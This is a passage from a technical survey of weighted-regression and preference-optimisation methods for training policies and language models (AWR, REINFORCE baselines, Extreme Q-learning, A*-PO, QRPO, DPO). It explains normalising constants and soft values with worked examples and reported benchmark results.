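where the responses come from another policy μ and V is a number that the user chooses. REINFORCE is the classic policy-gradient method. When the responses come from the current policy, V changes only the noise in its gradient. With responses from another policy, V also changes what the model learns.

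We can write r − V as (r − V_μ) + (V_μ − V), where V_μ is the average reward under μ. The second term multiplies log π by the same number for every response, so it is behaviour cloning with strength V_μ − V. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret a lower baseline this way. Lowering V puts more emphasis on imitating good responses and less on suppressing bad ones.

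The cup example shows how much depends on V. The operator averages 5 points, and the table gives the policy that exact gradient training eventually reaches from the operator's policy:

| V | Handle | Rim | Push | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 4.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Setting V = 0 gives one round of reward-weighted regression. As V approaches 5 from below, the policy concentrates on the best motion. When V is far above 5, every record lowers the probability of its own action, and the policy settles on gripping the rim only because the operator did so so often. Arnal and colleagues prove that the method improves on μ when V is no higher than the expected reward. They conclude that training on another policy's responses should focus more on successes than on failures,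 and confirm this on a simple bandit problem and on language models trained to reason.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) provides an outside test of the lower baseline on mathematics. Average accuracy was 48.4% with the lower baseline and 46.4% with GRPO. The gains came from benchmarks such as GSM8K (85.8% versus 80.4%), but the lower baseline did worse on competition problems from AIME 2025 (14.2% versus 18.5%).

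Relying on successes also has a drawback. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) agrees that unrestricted negative weights eventually wreck the model, but points out that a baseline, early stopping or a KL penalty prevents this only by partly or fully ignoring the failures, which limits how much the model can learn from old data.

### Weights that depend on the difficulty of the prompt

A weight can also vary between prompts. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, address the loss of diversity that often accompanies better reasoning. They study advantages of the form

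A = c(p)(r − b)

where p is the model's average success rate on a problem. They report that b controls the stability of training, while c controls how success grows when the model gets more attempts at a problem. Their method, FADE, adjusts the weights automatically by monitoring the training run.

If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the responses come from the current policy, the average gradient for a problem is c(p) times the gradient of p. Choosing c(p) = k(1 − p)^(k−1) maximises 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For k = 8, c is 3.8 on a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.06 on one that it solves half the time. Training then puts little weight on making an already reliable answer more certain, which leaves more probability for alternative solutions.

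Exponential advantage weights turn out to have the same form. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage is 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one, and a little algebra gives

exp(A/β) = c(p)(r − b), with c(p) = (e^(1/β) − 1) e^(−p/β) and b = −1/(e^(1/β) − 1)

The baseline b is always negative, so AWR stays within the range where Arnal and colleagues guarantee improvement. AWR also gives more weight to hard problems. At β = 0.2, c is 55 times as large for a problem with a 10% success rate as for one with a 90% success rate.

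### AdvantageFlow and image models

Many image models are flows, like some of the robot policies above. Nobody can compute the exact likelihood of a flow's output, as Zhou and Levine note, so the weights again multiply the flow's training loss. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained this way with reward weights can collapse to a narrow range of images. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) also criticizes non-negative weights because they never actively discourage poor images, which far outnumber good ones.

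Kveton, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AdvantageFlow*, therefore use advantages with their signs. Let a be a finished image, a_t a noisy version of it and f(a_t) the model's prediction of the finished image. The loss is

A ‖f(a_t) − a‖² + γ ‖f(a_t) − f_old(a_t)‖² + λ ‖f(a_t) − f_ref(a_t)‖²

where f_old belongs to the slowly updated model that generates the images and f_ref to the original model. If A is negative, the first term alone has no minimum, because the prediction can always move further from the bad image. The total has one whenever A + γ + λ is positive. Kveton and colleagues guarantee this by clipping A to between −1 and 1 and setting γ = 1.1.

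The γ term does more than stabilise training. If f_old correctly predicts the average finished image for each noisy one, this term has the same average gradient as imitating every generated image with weight γ. Apart from the small λ term, AdvantageFlow therefore fits a distribution proportional to

(1 + A/γ) p_old(a|s)

where p_old is the distribution of generated images. These weights are all positive, running from 0.09 for the worst images to 1.91 for the best. So on average the signed loss has the same solution as a positively weighted one, and using f_old mainly reduces noise in the gradient. They are also the linear approximation to exp(A/γ), as in MARWIL's driving-simulator comparison. The exponential itself would range from 0.40 to 2.48 and so suppress the worst images less.

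Kveton and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step and four images per prompt. The rewards came from a program that checks whether an image contains the requested text and from models such as PickScore that predict human preferences. They report that AdvantageFlow beat both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT. Flow-GRPO applies policy gradients to the generation steps, and they show that DiffusionNFT is closely related to a version of their loss with γ = 1 − A. Each run took at most 35 hours on one H100 processor.

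Tang, Xie and Lin (2026) found in *MeanFlowAdvantage* that the same loss also works for models that generate an image in very few steps. Their four-step model matched or beat a 40-step DiffusionNFT model on six of eight measures.

### The score each method needs

| Method | What it trains on | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| RAML | Edited copies of a correct output | A correct output for each input and a distance from it |
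| AWR, as tested in 2023 | The model's own responses | A reward model's score for each response |
| DAR | Several new responses per prompt | A score from a language model or a reward model |
| LAD | A group of responses per prompt | An automatic check of each response |
| REINFORCE with a tunable baseline | Responses from another policy | A numerical reward for each response |
| FADE | The model's own attempts at each problem | A reward for each attempt and the success rate per problem |
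| AdvantageFlow | Several new images per prompt | A score from a program or a reward model |

All of these methods need a scalar score for each output. RAML comes closest to doing without one, because nobody has to judge its training outputs, but it still computes a score from the correct answer. The other methods use human preferences only through a reward model that first converts them into scores. The preferred response in each pair could be given a reward of 1 and the other 0, but then a good response that lost to an excellent one would score lower than a poor response that beat a terrible one.

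## The normalising constant: dropped or estimated

Most weighted-regression papers leave out Z(s). The exact objective divides every weight by Z(s), so each visit to a state counts equally on average. Without the division, a state's total weight is multiplied by Z(s), but the relative weights of its actions stay the same. The optimum is therefore still π* if the policy's action probabilities can be set separately in every state. If they can't, the policy will fit states with a large Z(s) more closely at the expense of others.

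In the three-action state from before, μ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), Q = (1, 2, 4) and β = 1, so Z is about 2.17. A second state has the same μ, but its three actions are equally good, so every advantage is zero and Z = 1. The data contain both states equally often, and the network can't distinguish them, so it outputs the same action probabilities in both.

| Weight on each record | Total weight, first state to second | Shared policy | Expected Q in the first state |
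|---|---|---|---|
| exp(A/β)/Z | 1 to 1 | (0.30, 0.23, 0.48) | 2.66 |
| exp(A/β) | 2.17 to 1 | (0.22, 0.20, 0.58) | 2.94 |
| exp(Q/β), second state worth 0 | 14.5 to 1 | (0.12, 0.16, 0.72) | 3.32 |
| exp(Q/β), second state worth 5 | 1 to 10.2 | (0.46, 0.29, 0.25) | 2.03 |

Leaving out Z improves the policy here because the choice of action matters only in the first state. With exact advantages, Z is largest where a rare action is much better than the rest, which is often where extra weight is useful. But a single overestimated Q also inflates Z. The last two rows have no baseline, and in the last one a high-value state with nothing to learn gets far more weight than the first state.

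### Subtracting V, and AWAC's test

In their paper on critic-regularized regression, Wang and colleagues say that Z(s) is hard to evaluate from a fixed dataset. Instead of computing it, they subtract V(s), which they describe as an approximate normalisation for each state. In the first state above, this reduces the total weight from 14.5 to 2.17, whereas full normalisation would reduce it to 1.

The recorded actions alone give a poor estimate of Z. If each state occurs only once, the estimate for that state is the weight of its single action. Dividing by it gives every record a weight of 1, which is behaviour cloning. A useful estimate needs several actions per state and a critic to score them.

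Nair and colleagues observed that earlier papers had dropped Z(s) without any specific justification. They derived upper and lower bounds on it, which are generally loose, and then tested an estimate in AWAC based on 10 sampled actions per state. The table gives success rates after practice:

| Task | Z left out | Z estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the pen | 98% | 84% |
| Opening the door | 95% | 0% |
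| Carrying the ball | 54% | 0% |

Their explanation is that the states in the buffer already differ from those the new policy will visit, so preserving the buffer's proportions has limited value. A flexible network should also be fairly insensitive to moderate changes in these proportions, but errors in estimating the constant add noise to every update.

That noise can be enormous at AWAC's temperature of 0.3. In the three-action state, Z would be about 220, almost all of it from the best action. Ten draws from μ miss that action 11% of the time, and when they do, the estimate of Z drops to about 0.55. A record of the best action would then get a weight of nearly 2,000 instead of 5.

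The test is a good reason not to divide by a rough estimate of Z from 10 samples, but it doesn't show that exact normalisation is harmful. The paper's formula averages over actions from the current policy, whereas the exponentiated target requires an average over μ. If the policy in the three-action state has already reached π* at β = 1, the weights average 1.40 under the policy but 0.48 under μ. The last step of the formula also omits the exponential. This may be a misprint, but if the code did the same, it divided by an average advantage that should be zero. The paper reports no error bars for these results.

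### The soft value

If we compute Z with Q in place of A, β log Z(s) is itself a value function, often called the soft value:

V*(s) = β log E[exp(Q(s,a)/β)], with a drawn from μ

The soft value is the highest value of E[Q(s,a)] − β D_KL(π ‖ μ) any policy can reach. In the three-action state at β = 1, the best policy has an expected Q of 3.41 and a divergence penalty of 0.74, so the soft value is 2.67, the logarithm of 14.5. As β grows, the soft value falls towards the plain average Q of 1.9, and as β approaches zero, it rises towards the maximum Q of 4.

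Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, splits the soft value into two parts:

V*(s) = E[Q(s,a)] + β D_KL(μ ‖ π*)

where the average is again over μ. Here the parts are 1.9 and 0.77. Subtracting V removes the first part and leaves the second, so CRR's normalisation is accurate only where the target stays close to the data. Subtracting V* removes both:

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V*(s))/β)

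These weights average exactly 1 in every state, so a method that learns V* doesn't need a separate estimate of Z.

### Extreme Q-learning

Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, fit the soft value directly to recorded actions. With u = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β, they minimise the average over the data of

exp(u) − u − 1

Setting the derivative with respect to V(s) to zero gives the normalisation condition E[exp(u)] = 1, whose solution is V*(s). Gradient descent on the loss therefore estimates β log Z without sampling actions or modelling μ.

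Garg and colleagues arrived at this loss through extreme value theory. The maximum of many random numbers tends to follow the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, if large values are rare enough. Q-learning takes maxima repeatedly, so its errors might follow a similar distribution. They measured the errors of SAC's critic on a simulated running cheetah and found that a Gumbel curve fitted them better than a normal one. The loss is minimised at the soft value whether or not the errors have this shape.

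The rest of the method closely follows implicit Q-learning (IQL), both in fitting Q and in extracting the policy. The main difference is that V is a soft value instead of an expectile. The table adds up scores on D4RL:

| Datasets | IQL | Extreme Q-learning, one setting per group | Extreme Q-learning, tuned for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine locomotion datasets | 693 | 725 | 753 |
| Six ant mazes | 378 | 386 | 421 |
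| Three kitchen datasets | 160 | 201 | 219 |

The middle column gives the fairer comparison, since IQL also used the same settings within each group. The gain is clear on the kitchen tasks and small in the mazes. Training took 10 to 20 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for IQL.

However, this loss is hard to optimise, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. A record whose Q exceeds V by 5β pulls V up about 150 times as hard as a record 5β below V pulls it down, so a few actions with overestimated Q-values can dominate the fit. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) addresses this by expanding the exponential as a power series. The loss becomes u²/2 + u³/6 + …, where u = (Q − V)/β. Keeping only the first term gives ordinary least squares, which makes V the plain average of Q. Adding later terms moves the estimate closer to the soft value but restores some of the sensitivity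 to large errors.

### Regression on the log-ratio

Several methods for language models drop the weighted likelihood and fit the logarithm of the target instead. For a single response with reward r, the target satisfies

β log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) − V*(s)

so the policy can learn by minimising the squared difference between the two sides. If V* is correct and the network can represent π*, the loss is zero at π* whichever policy wrote the responses. Unlike weighted regression, however, this method can't simply drop Z. An error in V* shifts the target log-ratio of every response to a prompt, and no policy can make all responses more likely at once.

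One shortcut is to replace V* with the mean reward, which is accurate only when β is large. The developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models used this version. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* and proved that it exactly solves a different problem, one with an extra penalty on large changes in probability. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and β = 0.1. One exact update would raise its accuracy to 99.96%, while the mean-reward version would raise it to about 75%.

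The shortcut is also less sensitive to small samples. Suppose we estimate the target for a wrong answer from seven other responses, and all seven are wrong too. We then estimate log Z as 0 instead of 7.7, so the target log-ratio is 0 instead of −7.7. With the mean reward, the target is 0 instead of −1. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, Xu and colleagues found that the mean-reward version was more stable than GRPO and performed better.

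Zhang instead treats the unknown constant as the intercept of the regression. For the current policy π_θ, the best intercept is the average reward plus β D_KL(μ ‖ π_θ). This sum equals V* when the policy reaches the target. If the method works token by token with advantages, the average advantage is zero and only the divergence term remains, which can be computed from the two models' next-token probabilities. *TokenRatio* (2026) trains a small network on top of the language model to predict log Z directly for each partial response.

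### A*-PO: eight reference samples per prompt

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate V* before training starts. Their method, A*-PO, has two stages. In the first, the reference model writes N = 8 responses to each prompt, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The estimate is

V̂*(s) = β log [(1/N) Σᵢ exp(r(s,aᵢ)/β)]

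In the second stage, the current policy writes one response per prompt and training minimises

(β log [π_θ(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] − r(s,a) + V̂*(s))²

The first stage needs no gradients and runs in parallel, and the second needs neither a critic nor a group of responses.

In practice, the first stage uses a temperature of β = 0.5 and the second uses β = 0.001. The higher temperature in the first stage smooths the estimate. If the reference model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail 66% of the time, giving an estimate of 0. The true soft value is 0.14 at β = 0.5 but 0.997 at β = 0.001, so the same eight failures would cause a much larger error at the lower temperature.

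But the mismatch means that no policy can match the regression targets exactly. Suppose two of the eight responses are correct. The estimate is then 0.48, and a correct response has a target of 0.52, which requires a log-ratio of 520 at β = 0.001. If the reference model's true success rate is 25%, the total probability of its correct responses can increase at most fourfold. Even a log-ratio of 50 changes the error by only 0.05, so the update is nearly a policy gradient with V̂* as a fixed baseline. The convergence proof assumes a single temperature, so it doesn't cover this version.

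That proof still helps explain why eight samples can be enough. With rewards of 0 and 1, the bound on the error from estimating V* depends on the reference model's lowest success rate and does not diverge as β shrinks. In practice, this requires a reference model that can already solve every training problem some of the time.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on 7,500 competition-style mathematics problems. The times include the first stage. REBEL regresses the difference in reward between two responses.

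| Method | Hours | Peak memory | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 93% | 74.4 | 55.5 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 78% | 73.2 | 55.9 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 99% | 74.6 | 56.9 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 77% | 76.2 | 56.3 |

The time savings are more convincing than the accuracy gain, since 1.6 points on MATH500 is eight problems. GRPO also had only two responses per prompt, which makes its group average noisy. On longer reasoning with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, A*-PO took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO. Its average accuracy on four competitions was 21.6%, close to PPO's 21.5%. But when each model had 32 attempts at every problem, PPO solved 55.0% and A*-PO solved 50.8%.

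Brantley and colleagues also varied the number of reference samples used for the estimate. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved with more samples and levelled off at about eight. Discarding the problems on which all eight samples failed cut training time by 28% and slightly improved accuracy.

### Quantile rewards with a known Z

Scores from a reward model are harder to handle because they have no fixed upper limit. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, so it depends only on the distribution of that model's rewards. Rare high rewards dominate this average. By their calculation, a usable estimate would take around 10⁴⁰ samples if rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1.

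Their method, QRPO, changes the reward so that Z is known in advance. The new reward, R_q, is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than the given response. If rewards are continuous, R_q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for responses from the reference model, whatever the prompt. The constant is then an integral with a simple answer:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

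and the loss for each response is

(R_q(s,a) − β log Z − β log [π_θ(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)])²

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so responses above the 77th percentile should become more likely and those below it less likely. At β = 0.003, only the top 1.7% should become more likely. The largest increase is for a response at the very top, which becomes about 1/β times as likely.

QRPO still has to estimate R_q from samples, but an error in a percentile doesn't pass through an exponential. Matrenok and colleagues generated between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt, once, before training. More reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference model. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were enough, because nearly all the training responses ranked near the top.

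Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO (a method related to DPO that adjusts for response length), training 225 models with each method. The first four rows below show length-corrected win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. The last row shows the percentage of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
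| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO was best or tied for best in every row, though its lead over SimPO was small with Mistral. It trained directly on scores, which came from a reward model on the chat tasks and from the share of tests passed on LeetCode. The preference pairs for DPO and SimPO were derived from those same scores, so the comparison suggests that turning scores into preferences discards useful information. It doesn't show whether scores would beat preferences collected from people.

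On the chat tasks, the preference-trained models also favoured longer answers. Matrenok and colleagues found that the policy's log-ratio rose clearly with response length for DPO and SimPO, but much less for QRPO and REBEL. The reward model had been built to resist this bias, and they suspect that reducing its scores to a choice between two responses reintroduced it.

Using percentiles makes Z known but changes the objective. Percentiles ignore the size of the gap between two rewards, so a response slightly better than the reference model's best one counts the same as a far better one. As the policy improves, most of its responses reach the top percentile and the reward stops distinguishing between them, unless the user updates the reference model and generates new samples. The formula for Z also fails when rewards take only a few values, such as right and wrong, so QRPO then has to estimate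 how often each value occurs and compute Z from those frequencies.

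## From scalar rewards to preference pairs: the steps to DPO

Weighted regression uses rewards to fit a policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the same exponentiated target and solves it for the reward, so that the policy's probabilities determine a reward for every response. The normalising constant Z(s) cancels in the derivation, so it does not need to be estimated.

### Solving the target for the reward

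With the reference policy in place of μ and the reward in place of the advantage, the target is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = β log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + β log Z(s)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(s) appears in both rewards and cancels:

P(a_w preferred to a_l | s) = σ(β log [π*(a_w|s)/π_ref(a_w|s)] − β log [π*(a_l|s)/π_ref(a_l|s)])

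Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown π* with a network π_θ and fit it to the recorded judgements by maximum likelihood. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β log [π_θ(a_w|s)/π_ref(a_w|s)] − β log [π_θ(a_l|s)/π_ref(a_l|s)])

This is the usual reward model loss, with β times the policy's log-ratio in place of the score. Fitting this reward also produces the optimal policy for it, so the reinforcement learning stage is unnecessary.

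In the three-action example, let μ be the reference policy and Q the reward. At β = 1 the numbers are:

| Action | μ | Q | π* | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.094 | −1.67 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2 | 0.153 | −0.67 |
| Third | 0.2 | 4 | 0.753 | +1.33 |

Each log-ratio equals Q minus 2.67, the soft value of the state. The log-ratios of the second and third actions differ by 2.0, as do their advantages. The model therefore predicts, without needing Z, that a judge prefers the third action to the second with probability σ(2.0) = 0.88.

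The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose we know only the reference probabilities and that the judges prefer the third action to the second 88% of the time and the second to the first 73% of the time. These frequencies correspond to reward gaps of 2 and 1. At β = 1, the new probabilities are therefore in the proportions 0.5 to 0.3e to 0.2e³, and dividing by their sum gives 0.094, 0.153 and 0.753 again. A language model does this division automatically, because its probabilities always add up to one.

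The temperature β changes the log-ratios but not the predicted preferences. At β = 0.5, the log-ratios of the third and second actions differ by 4.0, and multiplying by β gives 2.0 as before. With a smaller β, the policy must move further to represent a preference of the same strength. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a reward gap of 2 requires log-ratios that differ by 20.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that using the log-ratio as a reward doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express, provided the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. Among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, the log-ratio is the one whose soft value is zero. That constant also cancels in rankings of more than two responses.

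### What each loss does to a pair

The two kinds of training differ most clearly in their gradients. For one recorded action, weighted regression moves the parameters in the direction

exp(A(s,a)/β) ∇log π_θ(a|s)

Write r̂(s,a) for β times the policy's current log-ratio. For one pair, DPO moves them in the direction

β σ(r̂(s,a_l) − r̂(s,a_w)) [∇log π_θ(a_w|s) − ∇log π_θ(a_l|s)]

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this gradient into a positive-learning part, which raises the preferred response, and a negative-learning part, which lowers the other. Both have the same weight, and this weight is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. (The derivation in the DPO paper's appendix swaps the two responses inside σ, which would give the largest steps to pairs that are already in the right order. The main text has the correct formula.)

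Suppose a judge prefers the third action to the second, and β = 1. The multipliers of ∇log π_θ are then:

| Current gap in r̂ | Weighted regression, third and second action | DPO, third and second action |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | +8.17 and +1.11 | +0.88 and −0.88 |
| 0 (start of training) | +8.17 and +1.11 | +0.50 and −0.50 |
| +2 | +8.17 and +1.11 | +0.12 and −0.12 |
| +5 | +8.17 and +1.11 | +0.007 and −0.007 |

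Weighted regression needs the advantages to compute its multipliers, which then stay the same throughout training. DPO needs only the preference label. It directly lowers the probability of the rejected action, but this effect weakens as the gap between the two actions' log-probabilities grows.

If 88% of judges' labels favour the third action and 12% favour the second, DPO's updates balance at a gap of 2, where each majority label has weight 0.12 and each minority label has weight 0.88. Most datasets, however, contain only one judgement per pair. If the network can memorise that judgement, there is no opposing label to limit the gap, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. DPO then relies on early stopping and on generalisation between prompts, much as AWR relies on generalisation between states that occur only once.

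The fading weight is essential. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises log π of the preferred response and lowers log π of the other with constant weights. On summarisation, the resulting model repeated a single word. They attribute this to minimising a likelihood without constraint. Weighted regression avoids this problem because its weights are positive.

### Why win and loss labels can't serve as rewards

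If the winner of each pair has a reward of 1 and the loser 0, exponential weights make the winner count exp(1/β) times as much as the loser. As β shrinks toward 0, so does the losers' share of the total weight, and the method approaches ordinary imitation of the winners.

That limits how much the policy can improve. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, an action's share of the winners is twice its share of the data multiplied by its win rate. Imitating winners can therefore at most double an action's probability. In the three-action example, judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model produce these results:

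| Method | Policy | Expected Q |
|---|---|---|
| The data policy | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 1.90 |
| Imitating winners | (0.34, 0.32, 0.34) | 2.33 |
| DPO, β = 1 | (0.09, 0.15, 0.75) | 3.41 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | (0.01, 0.03, 0.97) | 3.93 |

No temperature β in the exponential weights gives a value above 2.33, because a higher β only adds the losing responses back in. The comparison favours DPO because these judges follow its assumptions exactly, but it shows how much information imitation discards about the size of the gaps.

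Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive the same reduction from the expectation-maximization view of reinforcement learning that underlies reward-weighted regression. With accept and reject labels as weights, the M-step becomes maximum likelihood on the accepted responses alone, which they compare to the binary filter in critic-regularized regression. They then add the rejected responses with a negative sign and maximise

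α E_acc[log π_θ(a|s)] − (1 − α) E_rej[log π_θ(a|s)] − κ D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

where E_acc and E_rej are averages over accepted and rejected responses. This loss doesn't require pairs. It can even train on rejected responses alone, by setting α = 0.

Much of the training effect in that case comes from the KL term. Minimising D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) amounts to imitating every response from the reference policy, accepted or not. In most of their experiments half the responses were rejected, and they used κ = 2 when training on rejections only. At those settings the imitation term exactly offsets the penalty on rejected responses, so the average objective is the same as imitating the accepted ones. Their default for training on both signals, α = κ = 0.5, instead leaves the rejected responses with a negative weight overall.

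A robot-stacking experiment shows how valuable the rejections can be. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a value function on 140,000 episodes and used it to label the actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad. The rewards were:

| Training signal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning all episodes | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Cloning plus accepted actions | 26 |
| Cloning plus rejected actions | 77 |
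| All of these | 93 |

Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to make the effect strong, with few good actions among the labelled ones, and say the effect may be weaker in more natural settings. When they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter language model, using both signals was faster than using either alone and was competitive with DPO. Using both was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model that supplied the labels.

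### DPO against training on preferred responses

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, they trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the true reward was known. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference policy. It beat a version of PPO with access to the true reward, although both methods have the same optimum in theory.

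The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, with each method at its best setting. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries brought no significant improvement over the starting model. In a separate test, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The same models also summarised news articles without further training, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

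On the third task, helpful and harmless dialogue, the reference model had already been fine-tuned on the preferred responses, and DPO improved it further. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the preferred responses in the test set. It also matched or exceeded sampling 128 responses and choosing the one with the highest reward, which requires more computation.

These results show that the rejected responses contain information that a model misses when it only imitates the preferred ones. But none of the baselines weighted its training examples by the exponential of a learned reward, so the results don't show that DPO beats weighted regression.

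### When pushing responses down helps

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared contrastive losses, which lower the likelihood of some responses, with losses that only raise likelihoods. The contrastive group included DPO and its variant IPO. The other group included reward-weighted regression and fine-tuning on preferred or top-scoring responses. Four of the researchers had worked on DPO, and another, Aviral Kumar, had co-authored AWR.

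Their main finding is that the benefit depends on where the best responses lie. In one set of experiments an artificial judge compared responses by length, so the researchers could choose whether the reference policy already produced good responses:

| What the judge preferred | How the reference policy treats the best responses | Result offline |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest response | Rarely produces them | DPO clearly better |
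| The length closest to the average of 203 | Often produces them | All methods similar |
| The shortest response, with most recorded responses cut short | Rarely produces them, but the data contain them | DPO clearly better |

The pattern was similar in a toy problem with ten-token responses. IPO beat reward-weighted regression by more when the reward peaked at responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. Adding a term that lowered the likelihood of poor responses closed much of the gap between plain imitation and IPO, which is good evidence that the negative updates caused the difference. In a one-token version with a well-placed peak, imitating the best responses beat IPO.

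With more realistic preferences, DPO raised the score from a separate reward model considerably more than fine-tuning on preferred responses did. This held for a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the AlpacaFarm dataset and for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback.

However, DPO didn't always make the preferred responses more likely. On UltraFeedback, it raised their probability and lowered that of the rejected responses. On AlpacaFarm, it widened the gap between the two but lowered both, so the lost probability went to responses outside the dataset. Tajwar and colleagues think the results differed because UltraFeedback pairs responses from models of different ability, which are easier to tell apart. When two responses share most of their words, a training step that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses made the rejected ones more likely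 as well.

Weighted regression increases probability only for actions in the data or actions the network treats as similar. DPO's loss doesn't specify where the probability it removes should go, so some of it can move to responses unlike those in the data. Tajwar and colleagues note that this extrapolation can produce good or bad responses.

They explain the advantage of contrastive training through the direction of the KL divergence. Offline weighted regression minimises D_KL(π* ‖ π_θ). DPO minimises neither direction exactly, but Tajwar and colleagues argue that it concentrates probability much as D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*) does. The directions matter even if the policy can represent the target perfectly, because training usually stops before either divergence reaches zero. For a policy with one free logit (an unnormalised log-probability) per action, a gradient step of size η changes each logit by

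- η(π*(a) − π(a)) when the target comes first;
- ηπ(a)[log (π*(a)/π(a)) + D_KL(π ‖ π*)] when the policy comes first.

They prove that the policy-first step shifts probability more aggressively in several situations, but the three-action example shows that it doesn't always do so. When the policy starts at μ, the policy-first formula simplifies to ημ(a)A(a)/β. At β = 1, the policy-first step raises the third action's logit by 0.42η, less than the target-first step's 0.55η. At β = 0.1, the policy-first step raises it by 4.2η and the target-first step by 0.8η. The speed advantage therefore depends partly on how sharp the target is, and a larger learning rate could make up some of the difference.

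Both groups of methods also improved when they trained on new responses from the current policy, labelled by a reward model. In the length experiments where good responses were rare, DPO with new responses performed best. New responses therefore complement the negative updates rather than replace them.

### A weighted loss that beat DPO

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*. Their method, variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR), trains by likelihood with the weights exp(r/β)/Z(s). They trained models from the Llama and Qwen families on 8,500 preference examples, with scores from a reward model, and tested them on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows average reward scores for a selection of the models:

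| Model | DPO from the base model | VAR from the base model | DPO after supervised fine-tuning | VAR after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.6 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 69.2 |

VAR's lead is largest when training starts from the base model, which has never learned to answer questions. Imitating good answers teaches the model to do so directly, whereas DPO is usually applied after supervised fine-tuning. The last two columns are therefore the fairer test, and in them the methods are close for three of the five models.

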